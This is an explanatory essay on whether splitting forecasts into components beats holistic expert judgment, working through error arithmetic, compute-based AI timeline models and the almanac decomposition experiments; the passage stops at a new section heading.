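# Do decomposed forecasts of AI progress beat holistic expert judgment?

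## What splitting a forecast means and how its errors combine

Forecasts of AI progress estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or how likely they are to reach it by a given year. Many of them concern transformative AI. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool the research organisation put online in 2023, defines this as AI that would, if widely deployed, bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. There is no agreed arrival date to score such forecasts against, so the methods behind them have to be judged by experiments on other subjects, by the parts of the forecasts, and by shorter-range questions that already have answers.

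In a holistic forecast, the forecaster names a date or probability outright, weighing whatever they know in their head. Most surveys of AI researchers collect this kind of forecast, called "global" or "direct" in older studies. In a decomposed forecast, the forecaster separately estimates several quantities, called components, and combines them by a stated rule. The components might include how much developers will spend on computing and how fast chips will get cheaper.

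The idea is much older than AI forecasting. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa wrote in 1968 that the spirit of decision analysis is to divide and conquer. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave reasons for this approach. People who split a problem can take more factors into account, and they can leave the calculation to a computer instead of doing it in their heads. They can also expect the errors in the parts to offset one another, at least partly.

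The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review of forecasting research by Lawrence and colleagues, who thought many proposals for splitting forecasts rested on "an act of faith". The review cites Goodwin and Wright's warning that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when the extra questions tire people out. Whether errors in the parts offset each other also depends partly on the arithmetic used to combine the parts.

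### Three ways to put the parts back together

The first rule is multiplication. To forecast its weekly sales, a bakery can estimate that the town buys 20,000 loaves a week and that its own share is 5%, then multiply the two to get 1,000. Most AI timeline models use this rule.

A company with three sales regions can instead forecast each region and add up the results. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, use "decomposition" only for products and call a sum "segmentation". Here decomposition covers both, since in each case the forecaster estimates parts and combines them, but errors behave differently in sums and products.

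The third rule is to multiply conditional probabilities, which are probabilities that take some earlier event as given. Suppose a traveller changing planes thinks her first flight has an 80% chance of being on time and that, if it is, she has a 95% chance of making her connection. The chance that both happen is 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%. She shouldn't use her overall rate of catching connections as the second number, because that number has to assume the first flight was on time.

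Her chance of making the connection is higher than 76%, because she might also make it after a late first flight. If she gives herself a 30% chance of making it when the first flight is late, that route adds 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%, and the total is 82%. This calculation uses the law of total probability. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the standard way to split a belief, in which the forecaster chooses a set of conditions that covers every case, judges the outcome under each, and weights the answers by how likely the conditions are. A forecaster who counts only one route will underestimate the total probability.

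### Errors in a product

For quantities that span a wide range, the natural measure of accuracy is the error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the true value, or the reverse, whichever is at least 1. A perfect answer scores 1, and overestimating by a given factor scores the same as underestimating by that factor. In an example from Armstrong and his co-authors, the true value is 10, and answers of 2 and 50 both have an error ratio of 5.

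Ratios become easier to handle as logarithms. Define the log error of an estimate as log₁₀(estimate ÷ true value), so that an estimate ten times too high has a log error of +1 and one ten times too low has −1. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. So if a forecaster multiplies components 1 to n, the log error of the result is

e = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

Two things follow. The first concerns bias, the average error that would remain if one could repeat the estimate many times. Biases simply add:

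bias(e) = bias(e₁) + bias(e₂) + … + bias(eₙ)

MacGregor and Armstrong illustrate this with two components that are each 20% too high, which makes their product 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). If three components are each twice the true value, the result is eight times the true value, and averaging the answers of a thousand forecasters who share the bias does not reduce that factor.

The second concerns scatter. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair:

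var(e) = Σ σᵢ² + 2 Σ ρᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the log error in component i, ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors in components i and j, and the second sum runs over each pair once.

A forecaster who knows very little about a quantity might make a holistic estimate with a standard deviation of 1.0 in log₁₀ units, or a factor of ten either way. Suppose she instead splits the quantity into three components that multiply together and that she knows much better, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, or a factor of two. If the three errors are independent, the variance of the product is 3 × 0.09 = 0.27 and the standard deviation is 0.52. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the covariances add 2 × 3 × 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.43, which raises the variance to 0.70 and the standard deviation to 0.84.

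| Estimate | Standard deviation (log₁₀) | As a factor | Median error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic, little knowledge | 1.00 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Three components at 0.3, errors independent | 0.52 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Three components at 0.3, errors correlated at 0.8 | 0.84 | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| Holistic, fair knowledge | 0.40 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

(The last column assumes no bias and a normal distribution of log errors.)

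Splitting the forecast helps a lot when the errors are independent, but the correlation removes most of the gain. People tend to forget the case in the bottom row, where the forecaster could already estimate the whole to within 0.4. Splitting then makes her forecast less accurate even with independent errors, because her error rises from 0.4 to 0.52. To break even, she would need to estimate each component to within about 0.23, or have errors with a correlation near −0.2.

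MacGregor and Armstrong state the same requirements in words. The target should be hard to estimate, the parts should have smaller relative errors than the whole, and the errors in the parts should not be strongly positively correlated. They add that these conditions are hard to turn into a procedure. That seems right, because a forecaster can usually tell whether a number feels unfamiliar but is much less likely to know how her own errors correlate.

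When one person forecasts every component of AI progress, the errors are likely to be positively correlated, because someone who is too optimistic about AI may overestimate future spending, the pace of chip improvement and the pace of new algorithms together. Giving each component to a different specialist might reduce this correlation, though specialists who read the same reports can share the same mistakes.

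### Errors in sums and in probabilities

Component errors matter less in a sum than in a product. If a company adds up three regional forecasts, the percentage error in the total is the average of the regional percentage errors, weighted by each region's true share of sales. Three equal regions with independent errors of 30% give a total with an error of about 17%. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the total is still only 30% off, whereas three factors that are each 30% too high give a product that is 120% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplicative splits are especially sensitive to correlated errors, and advises splitting only when people can estimate the components more accurately or more confidently than the target.

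Along a single chain, probabilities combine like any other product. Five steps that each have a true probability of 0.9 give 0.59 for the whole chain, but a forecaster who underestimates each as 0.8 gets 0.33. The law of total probability behaves more like a weighted average. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) analysed this case formally in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, using a measurement model from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that studies how reliable tests are. They derived an expression for the random error in a recombined probability as a function of the characteristics of the component judgements, and compared it with the random error of a holistic answer as a percentage change.

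A simple version shows how this works. Let p be the probability of the condition, and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of the outcome with and without it. The recombined probability is pq₁ + (1 − p)q₂. If every judgement carries an independent random error with standard deviation s, the variance of the result is approximately

s² × [p² + (1 − p)² + (q₁ − q₂)²]

Splitting reduces random error whenever the bracket is below 1. For the traveller, p is 0.80, q₁ is 0.95 and q₂ is 0.30. If each judgement has an error of 5 percentage points, the recombined answer has an error of about 5.3 points, slightly more than the 5 points assumed for a holistic answer. This is because her condition is much more likely to hold than not, and the outcome depends heavily on it, so an error in its probability matters a lot.

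Now suppose she conditions on something nearly irrelevant, such as whether the connecting flight leaves from the north or south end of the terminal. She gives each end 50%, and puts her chances at 85% and 79%. The answer is again 82%, but the error drops to about 3.5 points, even though she has learned nothing useful about air travel. She has in effect answered the same question twice and averaged the answers, which reduces noise if the two errors are independent. They may well not be, because the two questions are almost identical.

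In an experiment, a decomposed forecast can therefore beat a holistic one just by collecting more judgements. Averaging those judgements reduces only random error. If the traveller is too hopeful about connections in general, both of her conditional answers will be too high, and so will their average. Kleinmuntz's *Psychometric Investigations of Decomposition Methods in Subjective Probability Assessment* sets out a research programme that estimates random and systematic error separately.

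Some evidence supports the prediction about noise. In the two experiments of *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students gave probabilities for 32 general knowledge questions, both directly and by conditioning on a related event. The researchers gave the questionnaire twice to see how stable the answers were. The conditioned answers were more reliable and more accurate than the direct ones.

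The simple formula's result depends heavily on the assumption that every judgement is equally noisy, whatever the condition. But a good condition may make the remaining questions easier. Andradòttir and Bier (1998), in *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis*, built a model in which the choice of condition changes both the conditional averages and the spread around them, and used it to work out when an informative condition beats an uninformative one. When the forecaster knows the probabilities of the conditions fairly well, the model's results resemble those for stratified sampling, where a pollster gets a more precise answer by dividing the population into groups whose members are alike.

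### The formula behind compute-based timelines

Most decomposed forecasts of transformative AI are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) sets out the steps from money to performance. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget b = f_h(i), where f_h is hardware price performance, the number of operations a dollar buys. The budget gives performance p = f_a(b), where f_a is algorithmic efficiency. As algorithms improve, a model needs less training compute to reach the same performance.

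Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimates that effective compute in the largest experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. Training compute accounts for a factor of 300,000 and algorithms for the remaining factor of 25. In orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, these are 5.5 and 1.4, which add up to 6.9.

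To get from there to a date, the forecaster needs a compute requirement, the amount of effective compute that she assumes is enough for the milestone. Call it R, and call today's effective compute C. If effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, then after t years its logarithm is log₁₀ C + gt. Setting that equal to log₁₀ R and solving for t gives

t = (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ C) ÷ g, where g = g(spending) + g(hardware price performance) + g(algorithmic efficiency)

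Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to ten, or one order of magnitude a year. Because the factors multiply, their contributions add when measured in orders of magnitude. They note that the uncertainties in the factors compound, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

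An error in the requirement, unlike an error in growth, shifts the date by a fixed amount regardless of the size of the gap. If the gap is six orders of magnitude and growth is one order of magnitude a year, the wait is six years. Setting the requirement one order of magnitude too high makes the wait seven years. If the gap were twelve orders of magnitude, the same error would change the wait from twelve years to thirteen.

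The forecast divides by growth, so an error in growth scales the whole wait. If true growth is 0.8 instead of 1.0, a six-year wait becomes seven and a half years, and a twelve-year wait becomes fifteen. The error recurs in every year of the forecast, so it adds more time when the milestone is further away. The effect is also lopsided, since growth of 1.5 would cut the six-year wait to four years, while growth of 0.5 would stretch it to twelve.

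Correlated errors also widen the range here. Suppose each of the three yearly contributions has a standard deviation of 0.15 orders of magnitude. If their errors are independent, total growth has a standard deviation of 0.26, and the six-year wait becomes a range of about 4.8 to 8.1 years at one standard deviation either side. If the errors are correlated at 0.8, the standard deviation rises to 0.42 and the range becomes about 4.2 to 10.3 years.

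Epoch AI's tool is a fuller version of the same calculation. In each simulated future, it draws a value for every uncertain component and multiplies investment, operations per dollar and algorithmic progress. The milestone counts as achievable in the first year the product exceeds the compute requirement. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of simulations that reach the milestone by then. Unlike the short formula, the tool also slows growth as spending and algorithmic progress approach assumed ceilings. The published specification draws the components independently. If their errors are correlated, the resulting spread of dates is probably too narrow.

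Several of the model's inputs, including the ceiling on algorithmic progress, are themselves holistic judgements from an internal poll of Epoch AI's staff. Every split ends in inputs that are not split further, and someone usually estimates these directly. In July 2023 Epoch AI replaced one of the polled numbers, the base rate of algorithmic progress, with a published estimate from computer vision. The model's structure made that number easy to find and change, which is a real advantage. But if the forecast improved as a result, the improvement came from better data, and splitting helped only by showing where to use it.

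### Scoring forecasts and comparing them fairly

Error ratios work for forecasts of quantities, but forecasts of events are probabilities and need other measures. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the usual illustration: of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a 30% probability, 30% occur in the long run. A single event cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated.

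Calibration alone is also too easy to achieve. Where it rains on 35 days in every 100, a forecaster who says 35% every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help. The Brier score penalizes such uninformative forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The forecaster who always says 35% scores 0.23. An equally calibrated forecaster who says 80% on 40 of the days and 5% on the other 60 scores 0.09.

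A fair test of splitting should change only the structure of the question. The same people, or groups formed at random from the same pool, should answer with the same information and effort. This is hard to do in practice. Armstrong and his co-authors tried to split each class of students at random, and in one of their three groups everyone had the same fifteen minutes. But the students with the holistic questions were free to break the problems down themselves, though few wrote any calculations on their papers. A test like this therefore compares a required breakdown with an optional one, which is arguably the comparison a forecaster cares about.

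Equal effort is the hardest condition to meet. MacGregor and Armstrong also assigned people at random in their experiments on almanac questions, but they gave those who worked through the components only half as many problems, because the components took longer. Sessions therefore lasted about as long for both groups, but the component group spent more time on each problem. That group also received extra information, because a breakdown reflects its writer's view of which factors matter. A stricter design would give the holistic group equal time on each problem and let them average several answers, to match the noise reduction from answering extra questions.

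Asking the same people for both kinds of forecast removes differences between groups, but the first answer can influence the second. Gomez and colleagues dealt with this by asking for the holistic forecast twice. Their 96 participants first gave the probability that a well-known person would take some action within 30 days, such as Theresa May calling an election. They then judged how likely the action was to succeed and how good the odds of success would have to be before the person acted. Finally, they gave the original probability again. Payment depended on what happened. Nearly 64% of participants gave at least one first answer that conflicted with their component judgments, for instance by calling an action unlikely when their other answers implied that it was worth taking. Judging the components resolved few of these conflicts when participants gave the probability again.

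Comparisons of AI forecasts fall well short of this standard. The builder of a compute model may spend months collecting data on chip prices and training costs, while a survey respondent simply writes down a year. If the model's forecast turns out to be more accurate, the extra research is as good an explanation as the splitting.

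## Estimating unknown quantities: the almanac experiments

The simplest way to test decomposition is to ask about quantities whose true values are already published. Researchers take a figure from an almanac, such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. They ask some people to estimate the figure directly and others to estimate its components, then score both sets of answers against the almanac. These experiments test estimation more than forecasting. But they have random assignment and true answers, which comparisons of AI forecasts lack, and much of the standard advice about when to decompose comes from them.

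### Early results in favour of splitting

Armstrong and colleagues found almost no earlier evidence when they planned their 1975 experiment. The one exception they cite is a 1972 study by Einhorn, in which splitting the judgment into parts gave better predictions of how long patients with Hodgkin's disease would live. They picked five quantities, ranging from one they thought easy to one they thought nearly impossible, and 151 business school students took part. Two of the researchers and another professor wrote the breakdowns before any of them knew the true answers. They looked for parts that people would know something about and relied heavily on percentages, which cannot go above 100.

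One question was how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. The answer was 51 million, according to Polaroid's annual reports. Students in the decomposed group estimated the US population, the average family size, the percentage of families with a camera, the percentage of those with a Polaroid, the number of packs a Polaroid owner used that year, and the percentage of packs that were colour. Suppose a student answers 200 million, 4, 70%, 20%, 6 and 80%. Her answers imply 50 million families, 35 million with cameras, 7 million with Polaroids, 42 million packs and 34 million colour packs, for an error ratio of 1.5. She needs no knowledge of the film business, and the only large number she has to estimate is the population, which she may remember from school.

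The students did this in three groups, under slightly different conditions. These are the median error ratios, with the holistic figure first and the decomposed figure second:

| Quantity | True value | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US families | 57 million | not asked | 1.3 → 1.3 | 1.4 → 1.2 |
| High school dropouts | 2.69 million | 5.3 → 2.2 | 5.4 → 2.3 | 5.9 → 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film | 51 million | 21.1 → 2.1 | 10.2 → 7.0 | 5.1 → 2.7 |
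| Pounds of tobacco produced | 1.8 billion | 103.2 → 2.1 | 18.0 → 7.4 | 9.0 → 5.7 |
| Postcards in a radio contest | 66.5 million | not asked | 831.3 → 147.8 | 351.0 → 184.7 |

The decomposed answers were significantly more accurate in nine of the thirteen comparisons and less accurate in only one. Decomposition also led to fewer extreme errors. Across all three groups, 64% of the holistic answers on tobacco were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones, even though the tobacco breakdown had fourteen blanks to fill in, including the number of cigarettes in a pound of tobacco, which very few people know.

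The gain varied a lot between groups. On tobacco, splitting the question made the median error 49 times smaller in Group 1 but only 1.6 times smaller in Group 3, mainly because Group 3's holistic answers were much better. Students in Group 3 were told to use the full fifteen minutes, while the others were told only that the task would take less than that. So some of the benefit in Group 1 may have come from making people think for longer, which a holistic forecaster can also do. The evidence for this is weak, because Group 3 also had reworded questions in reverse order, only about 25 students per group answered each version of a question, and the decomposed tobacco answers got worse from Group 1 to Group 3, which extra time would not explain.

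Breaking down the postcard question improved the estimates, but they were still far off. A Philadelphia radio station had promised a free rock concert to the high school that sent in the most handwritten cards advertising a chewing gum. The breakdown asked for the population of the Philadelphia area, the percentage in high school, the percentage of those students who took part, and the number of cards each participant sent. If the area had 5 million people and 7% were in high school, each of the 350,000 students would have had to write 190 cards to reach the actual total of 66.5 million. An answer 148 times too low is about 450,000 cards, or little more than one per student. Three of the four parts were easy enough to guess, but the number of cards per participant was nearly as hard as the total.

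In *Structuring Knowledge Retrieval*, MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988) tried to learn which part of the process helps. They asked 16 questions of the same kind, such as how many people US hospitals employ, and gave five groups different amounts of help. One group had none. A second listed the factors it thought relevant before estimating the total, and a third also estimated each factor. The other two groups received a ready-made breakdown and estimated its parts. One then judged the total freely, while the other combined the parts as instructed.

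Accuracy and agreement between participants generally improved as the assistance became more structured. This suggests that the benefit didn't come only from pausing to think about relevant factors, because then writing a list should have worked about as well as following the full calculation. But the researchers had chosen the parts, so the groups with the most structure also had the most help from them.

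### The 1994 experiment

MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that splitting helped only when a quantity was both extreme and uncertain, although these results suggested that it could only help. They argued that very large numbers mean little to most people, who replace them with something that feels more reasonable and so guess too low. Their example was a misprint in the 1975 article, which gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. Its authors missed the error in proof, and later writers repeated the figure without questioning it.

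MacGregor and Armstrong began by sorting the questions from the 1988 study. On five questions with true values of seven digits or fewer, where people's answers broadly agreed, the typical error ratio was 1.8 for holistic answers and 2.3 for decomposed ones, so decomposition made the estimates slightly worse. On six questions with larger true values, where answers varied widely, the error ratio was 99.3 for holistic answers and 3.0 for decomposed ones.

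These error ratios come from the geometric mean of each group's answers, which averages their logarithms. In the second comparison, the mean was still wrong by a factor of 99, which reflects a bias that most of the group shared. Splitting the question removed most of that bias.

However, the researchers had sorted these questions after collecting the answers, so they ran a new experiment with ten questions. They recruited 280 participants through advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and randomly assigned them to holistic or decomposed versions of the questions. Four of the true values had four digits or fewer, and the other six had at least seven. The researchers counted those six as extreme, although they had classed seven-digit values as ordinary when sorting the earlier questions.

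The abstract reports 1,078 estimates, though the sample sizes given with the results add up to 986. Each version of a question went to between 30 and 65 people. The error ratios are geometric means across individuals:

| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Holistic | Decomposed | Error after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3 times smaller |
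| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 1.1 times larger |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 9.6 times larger |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 1.9 times larger |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 | 20 times smaller |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 | 1.4 times larger |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 times smaller |
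| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50 times smaller |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 times smaller |
| Bushels of wheat per year, worldwide | 4.243 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6 times smaller |

Splitting improved five of the six extreme problems and worsened three of the four ordinary ones. Taken individually, the gains on the coin, the area of the country, car accidents and wheat were statistically significant, as was the loss on Argentine immigrants. The gains on shoes and trousers and the losses on presidents, bank failures and *TV Guide* were small enough to be chance. The combined result was significant for each set of problems, but the researchers warn that their tests overstate the significance because the same people answered several questions.

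On the extreme problems, decomposition improved accuracy by a median factor of three or four, with the six results running from slightly worse to 50 times better. These figures come from dividing the holistic error ratio by the decomposed one for each problem, as the last column does. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the improvement as roughly 20-fold, which overstates it. They subtracted the decomposed ratio from the holistic one for each problem and took the median difference, which was 19.78. A difference of 20 can be a minor gain, such as a fall from 120 to 100.

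The figure of 1.86 for car accidents also conflicts with the quartiles the article reports, so one of the published numbers must be wrong. A quarter of the decomposed answers were at or below 1.2 million, which is 20 times too low, and another quarter were at or above 63 million, which is 2.6 times too high. Even if all the other answers had been exactly right, the geometric mean of the error ratios would be at least 2.7. The gain from decomposition on this question was still very large, because three-quarters of the holistic answers were at least 16 times too low.

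### Why wheat improved and Argentine immigrants got worse

Before answering, participants rated their knowledge of six of the topics on a scale from 1 to 10. Among people given the holistic questions, wheat and Argentine immigrants had the two lowest ratings, 2.24 and 2.15. Yet splitting the question made the error 6.6 times smaller for wheat and 9.6 times larger for immigrants. Feeling ignorant about a quantity is therefore a poor reason on its own to split it.

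The quartiles help to explain the difference. This table gives the range that contained the middle half of the answers:

| Quantity | True value | Holistic answers | Decomposed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentine immigrants | 2,800 | 2,000 to 20,000 | 4,000 to 550,000 |
| Area, square miles | 3.5 million | 10,000 to 2 million | 2.5 to 5.8 million |
| Athletic shoes | 23.4 million | 1 to 100 million | 56 to 690 million |
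| Car accidents | 24.1 million | 100,000 to 1.5 million | 1.2 to 63 million |
| Men's trousers | 124 million | 1 to 100 million | 117 million to 3.4 billion |
| Wheat, bushels | 4.2 billion | 15 million to 30 billion | 4.5 to 35 billion |

When people guessed wheat production outright, the upper quartile of their guesses was 2,000 times the lower quartile. For the group that used decomposition, it was only about eight times the lower quartile. MacGregor and Armstrong also found that people agreed more about each component than about the total. Of the questions, wheat production best met their conditions for decomposition, because the total was extreme and poorly known and people knew the parts better.

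People who guessed the number of Argentine immigrants directly did fairly well, even though they thought they knew nothing. They presumably sensed that the figure had to be in the thousands or tens of thousands, and the middle half of their answers covered only a factor of ten. The breakdown replaced this guess with several parts, and people disagreed just as much about each one. If the errors in such parts are independent, the middle half of the products covers a factor of about 26 with two parts and 100 with four. The middle half of the actual decomposed answers covered a factor of nearly 140. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that the errors were not independent, so people who overestimated one part probably tended to overestimate others.

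One of the parts was the population of the United States. The researchers had assumed people would know it, but the median answer was wrong by a factor of 1.97. They point out that in practice a forecaster would look it up. But correcting it would at best have halved the decomposed estimate's error ratio of 47, leaving it almost five times as large as the holistic estimate's. Most of the error must have come from the other parts, which were harder to look up.

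The bank failures breakdown also ran through the population, and people got that wrong by a factor of 1.42. In both cases a small target depended on a very large component, so splitting brought in the kind of number that it is supposed to help people avoid. (The article dates the bank failures to 1993. That is probably a misprint for 1933, when about 4,000 US banks failed.)

### A rule for deciding when to split

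MacGregor and Armstrong turned their findings into a procedure. The forecaster first asks people to rate how much they know about the quantity or how accurately they could estimate it. If the problem is important, she also collects holistic estimates and divides their upper quartile by their lower to measure the spread. If people rate the quantity as more uncertain than the midpoint of the scale, or if the spread is above ten, she puts the question to about 20 people. If the average of the top quarter of their answers has seven or more digits, the quantity counts as extreme and splitting the estimate into parts is worth considering.

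Finally, she compares the spread of the holistic estimates with the spreads of the component estimates and the recombined answers. If people agree more closely when they answer holistically, she uses the holistic estimate. Otherwise, she splits the question into components.

The ten questions are not an independent test of this procedure, since its authors wrote it after seeing the results. Even so, following it would have led to the wrong method for car accidents, the question on which splitting helped most. Nearly everyone who answered that question holistically made the same mistake, so the middle half of their answers covered a factor of 15, compared with 52 for the decomposed answers. Under the procedure's last step, that narrower spread is a reason to answer holistically.

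This weakness matters for expert surveys too. A narrow spread of answers shows that people's errors are similar, either because the errors are small or because everyone shares a bias. Telling these cases apart requires the true answer or an estimate made by a different method. The decomposed estimate for car accidents was useful because it disagreed with the consensus.

The procedure does better on the other questions. Its final step correctly rules out splitting for *TV Guide*, where people agreed less after splitting. Its digit rule prevents splitting on Argentine immigrants, bank failures and presidents, where it made estimates worse, but also on the coin, where splitting would have helped slightly. The procedure leads to the more accurate method on eight of the ten questions, compared with six for always splitting.

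The digit rule is hard to defend as more than a rough guide. MacGregor and Armstrong note that the distance from New York to San Francisco becomes an extreme number when measured in inches. They also do not expect splitting to help with large numbers that people already know, such as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The 1975 question about families fits this, since the true value was 57 million but the median holistic answer was off by a factor of only 1.3 or 1.4. The number of digits seems to matter because people are often badly biased about large unfamiliar quantities. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether her holistic estimate is likely to be far off, and whether she can estimate the parts better.

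### Experiments that disagree

By contrast, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, found that decomposition produced no significant gain in accuracy or calibration. They asked participants for probability distributions, which showed how uncertain they were as well as their best guess.

Hora, Dodd and Hora also studied probability assessments of uncertain quantities in work published the same year. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, they found splitting more accurate for three quantities whose true values had at least eight digits, such as the 1986 sales of the Long's Drug Stores in Hawaii. Three quantities is a very small sample, but the result suggests that asking for distributions cannot by itself explain why Henrion and colleagues found no gain.

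Henrion and colleagues told their participants the US population, whereas MacGregor and Armstrong had people guess it. A correct component should make a decomposed estimate more accurate, so this difference should have produced a larger gain rather than a smaller one. It might have reduced the gain if people answering holistically also saw the figure, because it would have given them a sense of scale. The components in the Henrion study also don't seem to have been too obscure, since participants said they were easier to estimate than the whole, although people can find a question easier without answering it more accurately.

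Differences in how the studies measured accuracy probably explain more. MacGregor and Armstrong asked people for the probability that their answer was within 10% of the truth. The holistic group expected to be that close 38.9% of the time and was 10.9% of the time. The decomposed group expected 32.6% and achieved 9.0%. Splitting made some errors in this experiment many times smaller, but people who split were no more likely to be within 10%. Splitting mostly turned huge errors into moderate ones, which greatly improves a geometric mean of error ratios but doesn't change a count of close answers.

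Those figures also show that splitting improved calibration only slightly. The gap between expected and actual success shrank from 28.0 to 23.6 percentage points, but only because people became less confident after working through the parts, and they were still badly overconfident. Calibration may matter more than the best guess in a forecast of AI progress, since a user often wants to know how likely a very early date is.

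The choice of breakdowns could also explain part of the disagreement, because in the 1994 data splitting a question sometimes turned an underestimate into an overestimate. More than three-quarters of the holistic answers were too low for the area of the country, car accidents and men's trousers. More than three-quarters of the decomposed answers were too high for athletic shoes and wheat, as were nearly three-quarters for trousers. Splitting reduced the error on all five questions, but on shoes and trousers it did so largely by replacing an underestimate with a somewhat smaller overestimate. With slightly different breakdowns, those overestimates could have been as large as the errors they replaced, and splitting would have appeared to give no gain. The researchers' choice of breakdowns can therefore determine the result of a small experiment.

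If one method tends to give low estimates and the other high ones, it makes sense to use both. MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends splitting the same problem in several ways and reconciling the results into a single estimate. In the men's trousers question, the midpoint between the quartiles (on a logarithmic scale) is about 10 million for the holistic answers and 630 million for the decomposed ones. Their geometric mean is 79 million, much closer to the true value of 124 million than either.

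Combining estimates does not always help. For car accidents, both midpoints are too low, and the same calculation gives 1.8 million, which is much worse than the decomposed answer alone. A forecaster who doesn't know the truth can't tell whether combining will help, but averaging keeps her from relying entirely on the worse method. People also seem to combine estimates without instruction. MacGregor and Armstrong cite a 1991 study by MacGregor and Lichtenstein in which participants who had estimated a quantity by two methods generally settled somewhere between the two results.

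### How far the results carry

Fewer independent experiments support splitting than the number of citations suggests. Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, report that MacGregor's review covered three studies with 15 tests and found that splitting reduced error by 42% when uncertainty was high. The experiments already described also included 15 extreme and uncertain problems: three from 1975, six from 1988 and six from 1994. If these are the same problems, the review summarises those experiments and adds no new evidence. Each of the three studies also had MacGregor or Armstrong as an author.

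The participants were mostly students or readers of a student newspaper. They had no special knowledge of wheat or immigration, worked without reference books, and spent minutes on each question. Splitting may help such people more than it helps experts, because an expert is less likely to be wrong by a factor of 100. But it could also help experts more, because they can look up some parts of a problem and ask colleagues about others. MacGregor and Armstrong mention both possibilities but did not test them.

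The decomposed group spent more time on each question in 1994. That extra time is unlikely to explain a 50-fold improvement on car accidents, because the holistic guesses on that question shared a bias that more time would probably not have removed. It could more easily explain modest gains like those on shoes and trousers.

A more basic limit is that every almanac question has a known answer. The components also have true values, and the relationship between them is fixed. A population times a rate per person, for example, always gives a total. A forecaster has to predict the components too, and the rule connecting them may be wrong or may stop holding. An almanac experiment with a correct breakdown cannot measure errors in that rule, which could be the largest source of error in a forecast of transformative AI.

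MacGregor and Armstrong's digit rule implies that forecasters should estimate AI timelines holistically, because the number of years until a milestone is small. But the usual breakdown includes training compute, a figure with more than twenty digits for today's largest models. The Argentine immigrants problem likewise had a small target and a very large component.

The comparison is unfair to compute models in one way, because an error in the compute requirement shifts the date by a fixed number of years instead of multiplying the wait. Forecasters can also research current training compute, but nobody can look up the compute requirement. If forecasters know that requirement less well than the date itself, the experiments give no reason to expect a gain from splitting the forecast.

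The experimenters also wrote nearly all of the breakdowns, whereas a real forecaster has to write her own. The 1988 researchers named this as the main obstacle to applying their results. In 1975, Armstrong and colleagues compared 11 students who devised their own breakdowns for two problems with 11 who received ready-made ones. The students who devised their own did worse on both problems, though with so few people the differences were not significant.

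Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, examined this more directly. They gave people questions, each with a wrong answer, and asked whether that answer was too high or too low. After four questions, the participants took tutorials on how to build a breakdown from facts they knew or could estimate, and then wrote one for each of four more questions. Most learned to do it, but the share of correct decisions rose only from 65% to 69%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers called the increase unimpressive. They also found that a mistaken fact in a breakdown could seriously bias the result.

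## Forecasting trends, project durations and technology costs

Unlike the people in the almanac experiments, forecasters of AI progress have to predict the future, usually by extending a trend or estimating how long the remaining work will take. Researchers have occasionally compared decomposed and holistic forecasts of both kinds. In a 2006 review, which the forum post *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* also quotes, Lawrence and colleagues found surprisingly little research on decomposition from the previous 25 years, and only a few studies that tested it against a control group forecasting holistically. Two of those studies concern time series, which are measurements repeated at regular intervals, such as monthly sales.

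### Separating a trend from seasons and special events

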